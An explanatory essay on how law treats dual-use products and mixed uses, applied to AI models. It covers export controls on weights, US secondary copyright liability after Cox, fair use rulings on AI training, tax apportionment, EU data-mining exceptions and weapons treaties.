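The Bureau of Industry and Security had once planned to control the most advanced models by listing them. In January 2025, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The AI Act also uses training compute to pick out certain models.

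An entry like this applies regardless of a model's purpose. An official can tell from the developer's training records whether a model is covered, without asking whether it is for poetry or hacking, and the answer stays the same however people later use it. But the amount of training computation is only a rough guide to danger. It doesn't measure a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities or the strength of its guardrails, and developers keep learning to train better models with less computation.

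The control never took practical effect. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce the framework, and on 19 November 2026 it formally removed the entry and most of the rest of the framework. The entry was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, although his department had promised not to use it. The entry would not have solved his problem anyway, because it controlled model weights, and the people he wanted to keep away from Fable were using it by sending it questions.

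No entry now covers model weights specifically, but Part 744 still applies to weights that fall under the regulations. A company that knew its customer was a Chinese military-intelligence unit would need a licence whatever the model's size. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could identify the technical features that worry it and publish them under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that don't yet have their own entry. Developers could then check a model for these features before releasing it.

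## When one substantial lawful use protects the supplier: secondary liability in US copyright

Under US copyright law, one substantial lawful use of a copying tool can protect its supplier, even if many customers use the tool to infringe. This is roughly the opposite of the export rules, under which one feared use can restrict a whole shipment.

The rule limits secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for someone else's infringement. A student who burns a pirated film onto a disc infringes copyright directly. The company that made the disc burner has copied nothing, so the film studio has to argue that the company shares responsibility for the student's infringement. Studios often prefer to sue the company because it is easier to find than thousands of students and has more money.

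*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), by the law professor Tyler Ochoa, describes the two main kinds of secondary liability in US law, contributory infringement and vicarious liability. For decades, appeals courts held a company liable for contributory infringement if it knew of the infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it. A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement, even if it doesn't know the infringement is happening. The substantial-lawful-use rule is part of the law on contributory infringement.

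### From Ben Hur to the video recorder

The Supreme Court first found contributory infringement in 1911. The Kalem Company made a short film of the novel *Ben Hur* without permission and sold it to dealers. The Court assumed that the film itself was lawful and that only the public showings infringed. Kalem argued that people could also watch the film privately, but it lost because it had advertised the film to theatre owners as a way to put on *Ben Hur*. The Court distinguished Kalem from a liquor seller who merely suspects that a buyer plans to do something unlawful.

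In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), Universal and Disney sued the maker of the Betamax, a home video recorder. They argued that viewers infringed copyright by recording broadcasts and that Sony was liable for supplying the means. Sony's defence rested on time-shifting, or recording a programme to watch it later. Representatives of the four major sports leagues testified that they did not object to it. Fred Rogers, a children's television presenter, was glad that parents could record his show and watch it with their children when everyone was at home. The Court accepted this authorised recording as a substantial lawful use. It also held that time-shifting was fair use even when the copyright owner objected, as Universal and Disney did.

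Justice Stevens took the rule from patent law. Under the patent statute, a company is liable for selling a component specially made for infringing a patent, but not for selling a "staple article" suitable for substantial noninfringing use. A firm that sells ordinary bolts therefore isn't liable when a customer uses them to build someone else's patented machine. Stevens wanted to give copyright owners effective protection without letting them control unrelated trade. If Universal had stopped sales of the Betamax, it would also have stopped parents from recording Rogers's show, which it didn't own.

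Ochoa points out that Stevens stated the test in three ways in three consecutive sentences. In the first, Stevens referred to products "widely used" for legitimate purposes, which is a matter of actual use. In the second, he wrote that a product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and in the third he asked whether the Betamax was capable of "commercially significant" ones. Taken literally, "capable of" protects a recorder that most owners use for piracy, as long as they could put it to a real lawful use. A court applying this wording can also judge a product on the day it goes on sale, before there are any records of use. For a chatbot, this avoids the problem that users' changing habits cause under a primary-purpose test.

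The justices first voted five to four against Sony, and the result changed only because Justice O'Connor reconsidered. Americans owned about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial, and manufacturers had sold about 10 million by the time the case reached the Supreme Court.

### How Grokster's suppliers lost the protection

The defendants in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), Grokster and StreamCast, gave away software that let people send files directly to one another. Courts had already forced a predecessor, Napster, to shut down, partly because it kept a central index of files and could remove infringing ones. The newer programs had no central index, and their makers could not control them after distribution. An appeals court held that the Betamax test from *Sony* protected both companies because people could also use the software to share files lawfully.

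The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It read *Sony* as barring judges from presuming that a supplier wants infringement merely because it sells a product with substantial lawful uses and knows that customers misuse it. But if other evidence shows that the supplier is promoting infringement, those lawful uses don't protect it.

The Court relied on three kinds of evidence. Both companies had tried to attract Napster's former users, a known market for infringing copies. Neither had tried to develop filters, though the Court cautioned that this alone would not have been enough for liability. Both made money by showing users advertisements, so they earned more when people used the software more.

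### The billion-dollar verdict against Cox

Cox Communications sells internet access to millions of subscribers. In 2013 and 2014, Sony Music and other record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about accounts that their agent had linked to illegal file-sharing. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that each notice identified an account by its IP address, which several people may share. Cox had a 13-strike policy that started with warnings and could end in termination. In those two years, it terminated 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

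A jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement. It awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in total. The appeals court threw out the vicarious claim because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online, so Cox gained nothing directly from the infringement. It upheld the contributory claim because Cox, to avoid losing revenue, had kept serving accounts it expected to infringe again.

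On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent in just two ways:

- The provider induced the infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts.
- The provider supplied a service "tailored to infringement", meaning one that is not capable of substantial or commercially significant noninfringing uses.

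Cox had done neither. It had discouraged infringement, though not very effectively, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes. Knowing about the infringement and failing to cut off the accounts did not make Cox liable.

Thomas gave little reasoning for limiting liability to two routes. He noted that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and that the Court was "loath to expand" liability beyond its precedents. The record companies objected that this limit left no purpose for the safe harbours in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protect internet companies that meet conditions such as terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Thomas replied that the 1998 Act only adds defences, and that failing to qualify for one does not count against a company's other defences.

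Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the majority's limit of two routes to liability. She would have kept older common-law theories available, including aiding and abetting. Under that theory, a court can infer intent if a supplier knows that its help is substantially certain to result in infringement and goes ahead anyway. Cox did not know enough about its users to meet this standard. It could not have learned from three notices about a family's connection which member of the household was responsible, or whether a neighbour had the password. Connections to universities and hospitals served many more people.

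Ochoa prefers Sotomayor's approach, partly because the majority treated a service like a product. Sony had no further dealings with a customer who took a Betamax home, whereas Cox was still serving its subscribers when the notices arrived. A company that publishes a model's weights is in Sony's position, while one that runs a chatbot on its own servers has a continuing relationship with every user. If that company knew one account was repeatedly extracting whole novels, it might well be liable under Sotomayor's approach, but the majority's rule requires more than knowledge.

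### When the provider is the one copying

*Cox* concerns infringement by users and gives a provider no defence for its own copying, since direct liability does not require knowledge or intent. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let two adult-film companies continue a suit alleging that Meta downloaded their films to train AI models (*Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*). The lawful uses of the resulting models do not bring such copying under the *Sony* rule, although a developer may still argue that it was fair use.

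It is less clear who makes the copy when a chatbot prints a song or draws a film character at a user's request. Perplexity, which CNN has sued, says it can't be liable for its answer engine's automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. A provider can rely on *Cox* only if the court regards the user as the copier.

| What happens | Who makes the copy | Do the model's lawful uses protect the provider? |
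|---|---|---|
| A provider copies novels to train a model | The provider | No, though fair use may |
| A user has the model print a novel, and the court treats the user as the copier | The user | Yes against a contributory claim, unless the provider induced the copying or tailored its service to it |
| The same, but the court treats the provider as the copier | The provider | No |

Copyright owners therefore have a strong reason to bring direct claims over outputs. These claims could be slow to litigate, because outputs vary in how they differ from the original works, and owners will probably have to prove each infringement separately.

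### Which contributory claims have survived

Many copyright owners have given up their contributory claims against AI companies since *Cox*. Less than four weeks after the decision, music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics permanently dropped their contributory and vicarious claims in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026). In the litigation against OpenAI, the *New York Times* and other news publishers agreed to permanently drop their claims that OpenAI had materially contributed to users' infringement. Judge Stein then refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add new contributory theories against Microsoft, finding that they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints, according to the blog post *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (Chat GPT Is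 Eating the World, 2026). Because the publishers had conceded the main point, he did not have to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot.

Two claims have survived motions to dismiss, a stage at which judges must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. One concerned MiniMax, whose Hailuo service makes images and short videos from written prompts. MiniMax marketed it as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and advertised it with generated pictures of the plaintiff studios' superheroes. Judge Blumenfeld held in May 2026 that the allegations about this advertising were enough to state a claim for inducement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). MiniMax's position resembles Kalem's in 1911, since both companies used someone else's characters to show customers what the product could do.

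The other case, *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, concerned Nvidia's toolkit for building language models. The authors who sued said it included short programs for downloading and preparing The Pile, a dataset containing copies of their books. Nvidia compared the toolkit with Cox's internet service, because customers could use it for many lawful projects. The court considered only the short programs, which allegedly had no purpose except to speed up infringement. It let the authors proceed on both grounds for liability that *Cox* left open. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), the court held that inducement does not require advertising, because supplying code that downloads infringing copies can also be active encouragement.

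Under this approach, the outcome depends on what the court treats as the product, much as it depends on the choice of room under the American home-office rule. A supplier can't always protect a purpose-built tool by including it in a toolkit with many uses. But a court could undo the *Sony* rule if it let plaintiffs divide every product until they found a piece with no lawful use. Each of Nvidia's programs was a natural unit because it was separate code with its own function. No one could isolate a model's ability to recite a particular novel in the same way.

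A fine-tuned model would be harder to classify. Suppose a company trains a copy of a general model to reproduce one band's lyrics and sells it to fans. The Supreme Court defined "tailored" by what a service can do, not by what its designers wanted, so a model that may still translate letters and write code is hard to call tailored to infringement, even though it is in the everyday sense. The band would have a better chance of proving inducement, using the company's training choices, internal messages and advertisements. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) likewise advises that design and messaging will be critical for AI companies.

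Disney and other studios are in a dispute with Midjourney, an image-generation company, over how much encouragement counts as inducement. The studios argue that *Cox* still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney replied in August that the studios had not alleged any "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). A general statement such as "draw anything you can imagine" would probably not be enough. An advertisement showing a studio's character is much stronger evidence, because the company chose that example itself.

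### Whether filters matter

Under both *Grokster* and *Cox*, a provider does not become liable just because it has no filter for copyrighted material. But a missing filter can add to other evidence that the provider promoted infringement, as it did against Grokster. A working filter helps the provider, as Cox's warnings helped Cox, because it is hard to portray a company that blocks requests for song lyrics as encouraging them.

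Before *Cox*, installing a filter could also weaken a company's legal defense. In October 2025 a judge let the music publishers' secondary claims against Anthropic continue, partly because the judge took its guardrails against copyright violations as a sign that it could have known about users' infringement, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*. Basing liability on knowledge can discourage companies from looking for misuse. *Cox* removes most of that problem, because a provider no longer becomes liable merely for learning how people misuse its model.

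Ignoring specific complaints may still be risky. Six days after *Cox*, a federal court in California let a photographer's company continue its suit against Twitter, now X, which had allegedly ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. The judge distinguished the earlier case because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026). That distinction is hard to reconcile with Thomas's opinion, under which inaction does not prove intent. In a later case, eBay apparently removed the karaoke machines a copyright owner had reported but did not keep new listings off the site. The court found that knowingly leaving infringing listings up was not inducement, according to Goldman's *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*. Until higher courts settle the point, AI companies would be wise to respond to specific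 complaints.

### Certainty for suppliers and the cost to copyright owners

Under this rule, the more lawful uses a model has, the safer its provider is from contributory claims, whereas under a sole-purpose or taint rule each extra use is another way to fail the test. Ochoa dislikes much of the opinion but accepts that it gives lower courts a clear rule that should be relatively easy to apply. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, complain that the opinion "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'" but warn critics not to lose sight of the larger picture.

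Certainty matters because damages can be enormous. At the rate the jury set for Cox, a chatbot provider held liable for users' copying of 100,000 songs would owe nearly $10 billion. A company facing that risk might block every request that mentioned a song, including a teacher's question about its rhyme scheme.

The drawback is that suppliers have less reason to stop misuse they know about. Cox could evidently disconnect customers, since it disconnected hundreds of thousands for not paying. Sotomayor warned that internet providers no longer realistically face secondary liability, whatever they know and whether or not they act. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) quotes her as writing that the majority "dismantles" the incentives Congress had created. The same reasoning would let a chatbot provider leave a known weakness in its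 lyrics filter unfixed, as long as the provider never encouraged anyone to exploit it.

Vicarious liability formally survives *Cox*. The provider of a hosted chatbot can often block a request or close an account, so control is easier to prove than the other element, a direct financial benefit. A flat monthly fee would favour the provider, as it did Cox, but an image generator that attracted subscribers because it drew famous characters would be more exposed. Ochoa expects some courts to find such a benefit in services funded by advertising. Providers may also be liable under trademark law for conduct that copyright law now permits. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a company is liable if it keeps supplying its product to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. If users keep generating counterfeit labels that combine a company's logo with its cartoon mascot,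 the provider's knowledge could count against it in a trademark claim over the logo but not in a copyright claim over the mascot.

Defenders of *Cox* can reply that Congress can add specific duties. Thomas made a version of this point when he wrote that Congress ordinarily creates secondary liability expressly. Congress has already legislated against particular tools in section 1201, and it could also require safeguards. For example, it could require image generators to block a character within a week of a valid complaint or face a fixed penalty. A company would know what it had to do, and its lawful users would keep the rest of the product. Judges deciding what counts as a "material contribution" can't easily write rules that precise.

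The existing safe harbours would not serve this purpose. They cover internet access, temporary storage, hosting of users' material and search tools, and a newly generated picture fits none of these neatly. They also protect companies from liability, so they are of little use to one that was not liable in the first place.

The reply also depends on Congress acting. The head of the Recording Industry Association of America has called on policymakers to "look closely at the impact of this ruling", according to the ABA Journal, but Ochoa doubts that Congress can agree on a bill that satisfies the major interest groups. Until Congress acts, a songwriter whose lyrics people extract from a general chatbot may have to pursue the users one by one, unless she can show that the provider did the copying, encouraged it or profited directly from it.

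## Dividing a mixed use into parts

Under the *Sony* rule, taint rules and primary-purpose tests, a court gives one answer for a whole product. Apportionment instead divides the use into parts and treats each separately, which is why the plumber could deduct five-sevenths of his van's running costs.

Dividing a mixed use works only if someone can tell the parts apart and records them. If the plumber carries pipes and tents on the same journey, no log will show which miles were for work. If he keeps work and camping to separate days but never fills in a log, he can't prove the division.

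### Expenses with an identifiable business part

UK tax law requires a deductible expense to be incurred "wholly and exclusively" for the trade, but it allows mixed expenses to be apportioned. Under section 34(2) of the Income Tax (Trading and Other Income) Act 2005, in *Part 2 Trading income*, a trader can still deduct any "identifiable part or identifiable proportion" that meets the test. HMRC's *BIM42115* gives as examples a car that a trader also drives privately, and the lighting and heating of business premises where the trader also lives. The official notes to *Section 34* cite a case about how much of the remuneration paid by a company had served its trade.

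In *Caillebotte v Quinn*, which HMRC's *EIM31662* quotes, Mr Justice Templeman said that a trader could split the cost of a room by time and claim for the hours when he used it exclusively for business. The American lawyer who loses his whole deduction because his family relaxes in the den could deduct part of the cost under this approach.

Unlike the room and the car, which serve one purpose at a time, Ann Mallalieu's court clothes served two at once, so she never wore them purely for work. Under HMRC's *BIM37007*, a trader can't claim a "business" proportion of an expense merely because one of her reasons for it was commercial.

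However, the thing she pays for doesn't have to be divisible. Taxation (2007), a magazine for tax advisers, reported that HMRC would allow part of a household insurance premium even though the policy was a single, indivisible expense. HMRC would also allow part of the rental on a mixed-use telephone line, normally based on the proportion of outgoing calls, and would take the same approach to broadband. The share of outgoing calls is an allocation key, a measure for dividing a shared cost among its uses.

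If HMRC treated a chatbot subscription like broadband, a translator who paid £20 a month and used 150 of her 200 conversations for work could deduct £15. She might get a different figure by counting words instead of conversations, but either would be a reasonable estimate, and her chat history would support both.

### Software that serves staff and customers

American tax law has a rule for software with mixed uses. Companies can claim a tax credit for research spending, but usually not for spending on software they develop for their own internal use. Many programs are only partly internal. For example, a retailer's staff may use a stock database for accounting while its customers search it for products.

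The Treasury's name for this is dual-function software. The final rule, published in the Federal Register (2016), is now Treasury Regulation 1.41-4(c)(6)(vi). Officials presume that dual-function software is internal, but a company can claim for some of it in two steps:

1. It takes out the "third party subset". The Tax Adviser quotes the definition, which covers elements that *only* enable the company to interact with third parties, or that let third parties start functions or review data on its system. The company can treat these elements as software that isn't for internal use.
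2. It applies a safe harbour to what remains. If the company reasonably expects third-party interaction to make up at least 10% of the use of the remaining software, it may count 25% of the remaining research cost.

The company makes this forecast at the outset of development, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal.

Suppose a retailer has $1,000,000 of qualifying research costs for a new stock system. It spent $300,000 on a portal that only lets customers place orders and $700,000 on the shared database. It expects customers to account for 15% of the database's use. The retailer counts the full $300,000 for the portal and, under the safe harbour, 25% of the $700,000 for the database, which is $175,000. In total, $475,000 enters the credit calculation. If the retailer had applied the safe harbour to the whole system without first separating out the portal, it would have counted only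 $250,000.

The safe harbour is a rough substitute for measurement, as different forecasts for the $700,000 database show:

| Expected third-party use | Cost counted under the safe harbour | Cost counted in strict proportion to use |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | $35,000 |
| 10% | $175,000 | $70,000 |
| 25% | $175,000 | $175,000 |
| 60% | $175,000 | $420,000 |

The fixed fraction favors companies that expect between 10% and 25% third-party use and disadvantages those that expect more. But a company needs only one defensible forecast instead of years of usage records. The 10% threshold gives companies a reason to forecast optimistically, since raising the forecast from 9% to 10% adds $175,000.

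The first step also leads to arguments about where the boundary lies. During the rule-making, one commenter argued that inventory software is inherently customer-facing because it gets the right amount of stock to the point of sale. Almost any program affects customers in that sense. The word "only" in the definition of the third-party subset leaves little room for this argument.

A chatbot that a company sells falls outside this rule, because software developed for sale or licence doesn't count as internal. The method could still be useful for AI. An official can first separate the parts that divide cleanly and then apply a simple fraction to the shared remainder.

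### Judging each use of a copied work

US judges make a similar division when they apply fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. They weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Under the first factor, the copier has a stronger case if the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new, with a further purpose or different character.

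A judge has to decide what the use is before weighing the fair-use factors, and *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) made that step more important. Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and in 2016 his foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher. The U.S. Supreme Court considered only that licence. It held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith, and expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the portraits. Displaying a picture in a museum might therefore be lawful even if printing it on a magazine cover is not.

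In June 2025, two federal judges in California applied this reasoning to AI companies within two days of each other, but they divided the facts differently.

The first was Judge William Alsup, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Later it bought millions of print books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It kept all the files in a central library, from which its engineers chose books for training. Anthropic argued that all this copying had one use, training language models. Alsup found several and judged them separately:

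| Use | Fair use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying books to train models | Yes | The use was highly transformative, and the authors did not allege that Claude gave users infringing text |
| Scanning the purchased books | Yes | One digital copy replaced one paper copy, and Anthropic did not share it outside the company |
| Building a library of pirated books | No | The pirated copies replaced copies that Anthropic could have bought |

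The judge inferred the separate library use from what Anthropic did. The company had planned to "store everything forever", and it kept books even after deciding never to train on them again. Its stated goal of training models could not justify copies it kept for unspecified future uses.

Alsup also held gaps in the evidence against Anthropic, because it had to prove fair use. Anthropic had given the authors a spreadsheet showing what went into its various training sets, and then withdrew it. The record was too thin for Alsup to decide whether engineers had lawfully made copies from the library for purposes other than training. A company that wants a judge to treat its lawful uses separately therefore needs to be able to show which copies it used for them.

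The ruling left the claims over the pirated library for trial, and the parties settled for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That is misleading because Alsup had already held that the training was fair.

### Judging the copying by its final purpose

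Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, including at least 666 copies of books by the thirteen authors who sued it. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that downloading was "a different use" from copying during training, according to the order in midpage's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. But he held that he had to consider the downloading in light of its ultimate purpose, training Meta's Llama models. He concluded that the downloading was transformative because the training was. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) contrasts his single analysis with Alsup's three.

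Chhabria applied this reasoning even to an early download that, according to the authors, Meta used only to see whether the books made good training data. He called that a reasonable first step towards training, and added that fair use doesn't require a company to make as few copies as possible.

Some of the difference between the rulings comes from the evidence. Anthropic's staff had described a permanent library for general purposes, whereas the plaintiffs suing Meta could not show that it had downloaded any books for a purpose other than training. But the judges also disagreed about pirated copies that a company uses for training and then deletes. Alsup doubted that downloading such a copy could ever be lawful if the book was on sale. Chhabria wrote that calling the download piracy "begs the question", because a fair use analysis determines whether the copying was unlawful.

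Chhabria's approach spares judges from treating every preparatory step as a separate project, but it is hard to know how far to extend it. Meta downloaded some of the books with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file normally also upload pieces of it to others. The claim over that uploading is the last one left in the authors' case. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that Meta now argues any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use purpose. Uploading may have made the downloads faster, but it also gave strangers pieces of books, which they could use for reading. If a good final purpose covered that too, little would remain of the requirement to judge each use.

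In June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his fair use ruling, citing the conflicting decisions, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. On 19 October a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download or torrent two of the pirate libraries. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data it has since deleted, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026).

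The first US appeals court to rule on AI training also considered the final purpose, but it ruled against the developer. ROSS Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. ROSS trained the engine on questions that contractors had written from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held on 29 September that this was not fair use.

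ROSS pointed out that its customers never saw the headnotes. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) says the court looked beyond that intermediate use to the final purpose. Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the copying was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS's search engine only returned passages from existing judgments, and the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect parties to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases.

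A legal search engine's final purpose is easy to name. For Llama, Chhabria listed editing emails, translating and writing skits, and treated this variety as part of what made the copying transformative. But a general model can have some uses that compete with its training material and many that don't. Suppose a company trained a general model on Westlaw's headnotes and sold it as both a writing assistant and a legal research service. The same training copies would serve both products, as Mallalieu's clothes served both of her purposes, so a judge could not sort the copies into fair and unfair ones. The judge might still be able to divide the remedy by stopping the research service and leaving the writing assistant on sale.

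### The EU's two exceptions for data mining

EU legislators did some of the dividing in advance. Directive 2019/790, a copyright directive, has two exceptions for text and data mining, which means analysing works automatically to find patterns and other information:

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can rely on it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
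| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Can copyright owners opt out? | No | Yes, for online works by machine-readable means, for example |
| How long can the copier keep the copies? | For scientific research, including checking results | As long as the mining requires |

Both exceptions require lawful access to the works. A permanent library "for general purpose" like Anthropic's would be hard to fit within Article 4, even if the company had acquired every book lawfully.

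In the EU, a project that fails the research test in Article 3 can still fall within Article 4, as long as the owners haven't opted out. In the UK, where the mining exception covers only non-commercial research, a second purpose can leave the copier with no mining exception. Mistakes about purpose are therefore less serious in the EU, because the copier usually faces different conditions instead of a ban.

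### The LAION dataset

LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, published a free dataset that links images on the web with their descriptions. Companies have used such datasets to train commercial image generators. While compiling the dataset, LAION downloaded and analysed a picture by Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, who sued to stop it from using his work. According to the law firm Freshfields, LAION defended the download as temporary copying and as data mining, and argued that Kneschke had impliedly consented to it.

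The Regional Court of Hamburg ruled for LAION in September 2024 under section 60d of the German Copyright Act, which puts Article 3 into German law. It held that creating a dataset to give to the public free of charge serves a non-commercial purpose, "irrespective of any commercial use of the dataset by third parties" (translation in Pesch, 2025, *The case of LAION*). LAION's own purpose at the time of copying therefore decided the case.

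The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). It agreed that LAION could rely on the research exception as a non-commercial association that conducts AI research (Hogan Lovells, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*). It also held that a reservation in plain language was not enough for Kneschke to opt out under Article 4 (heise, *AI Training*). The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

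The Hamburg courts in effect divided the making of an AI product between the organisations involved. LAION needed an exception only for its own copying. A company that downloads the pictures to train an image generator makes new copies, and must rely on Article 4 or get a licence for them. This division is easy to apply because each organisation can know its own purpose and doesn't have to predict everyone else's.

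The weakness is that a company could avoid opt-outs at the collection stage by leaving the collecting to a friendly non-profit. The directive partly guards against this by excluding an organisation from Article 3 if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. But a dataset that anyone can download for free gives nobody preferential access, even if only a few companies can afford the computing power to use it. Photographers in Kneschke's position have to rely on their opt-outs against each company that later trains on their pictures.

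### Which parts of an AI service come apart

A foundation model's uses are easiest to separate after training. A provider can treat different copies, customers, functions or conversations differently:

| Unit | Example of separate treatment | What the provider has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | A hospital's copy of the model has to meet medical rules, while a bookshop's does not | Who runs each copy and what for |
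| Account | Only verified laboratories get help with research on dangerous viruses | Who the customer is |
| Feature | The provider switches off image generation in one country | Which functions are available where |
| Request | The model refuses one question and answers the next | What the user is asking |

Dividing a mixed use into smaller parts lets lawful users keep more of the service, but the provider has to know more about its users. To separate requests by purpose, it has to inspect people's conversations. Even a division that seems simple can fail if the provider lacks the necessary records, as Anthropic found when it could not tell foreign users of Mythos and Fable from American ones.

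Dividing use into small units creates a further problem, because someone can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and spread them over several accounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with a similar tactic by adding up the chips in linked data centres. A chatbot provider could look for patterns across conversations, but would find it harder to tell which conversations belong together. A company that publishes its model's weights can't make any of these divisions once people have downloaded them, because it can't close their accounts or refuse their requests.

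All the uses share the training run and the weights, but a provider can divide the cost of training with an allocation key, such as each use's share of requests or revenue. Suppose it spent $200 million on a model, and university researchers send 30% of the requests but bring in only 5% of the revenue because they pay a reduced price. The researchers' share of the training cost is $60 million by requests and $10 million by revenue. Neither figure is the true one, because the training run would have cost $200 million without any researchers. A judge might find no principled way to split that cost, just as the Court of Appeal found none for BlackRock's interest.

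Tax officials can accept this. They can choose a reasonable key, as HMRC did with outgoing calls, and require the company to apply it consistently. The shares will add up to the $200 million that the company spent, and the worst result of a poor key is that someone pays too much or too little tax.

Harm doesn't follow shares of use in the same way. Take again a provider that handles ten billion conversations a month, a thousand of which are attempts to get help with a chemical weapon. If a tax authority disallowed the matching share of the $200 million training cost, the provider would lose $20 of its deduction. That would be correct accounting, but one successful attempt could kill many people. And if lawful use doubled, the dangerous share would fall by about half, even though there would still be a thousand attempts.

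The provider can't divide the model's weights by use, so it can only refuse the requests it recognises. The outcome of the others depends on what the shared model can do, and the provider has to consider that before it knows who will use the model or why.

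## Foreseeable outcomes: oversight of dual-use research

The weapons treaties ban certain materials according to purpose, because governments could not outright ban materials that also have peaceful uses. Factories make plastics from phosgene, a gas that killed many soldiers in the First World War, and doctors treat muscle spasms with tiny doses of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Research oversight has moved from considering a scientist's purpose towards considering the foreseeable outcomes of the work, because hardly any scientist who makes a pathogen more dangerous wants to hurt anyone.

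### What the weapons treaties ban

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 commits governments never to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article doesn't list specific agents, so it also covers pathogens created later.

Article II of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention defines toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

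Types and quantities matter because a government can always claim a peaceful purpose. A clinic has good reason to keep a few vials of botulinum toxin, but an army barracks has no peaceful reason to keep a kilogram. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits each country to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as sarin, for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. Under US criminal law, someone who knowingly possesses a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies can go to prison, even if prosecutors can't prove a plan to use it.

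The chemical treaty can also classify parts of the same output differently, depending on their purpose. If a factory made 100 tonnes of phosgene, sold 98 to plastics companies and set aside two for artillery shells, only the two tonnes would be chemical weapons.

Quantity is weaker evidence in biology, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from one vial. It would be almost useless as evidence for model weights, which anyone with one copy can easily duplicate. The type of model is more informative. A model trained on ordinary web pages fits many peaceful purposes. A developer who trained a model only to predict how a virus could evade vaccines would have more to explain, though a vaccine designer might have a good reason.

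### Why research rules turned to foresight

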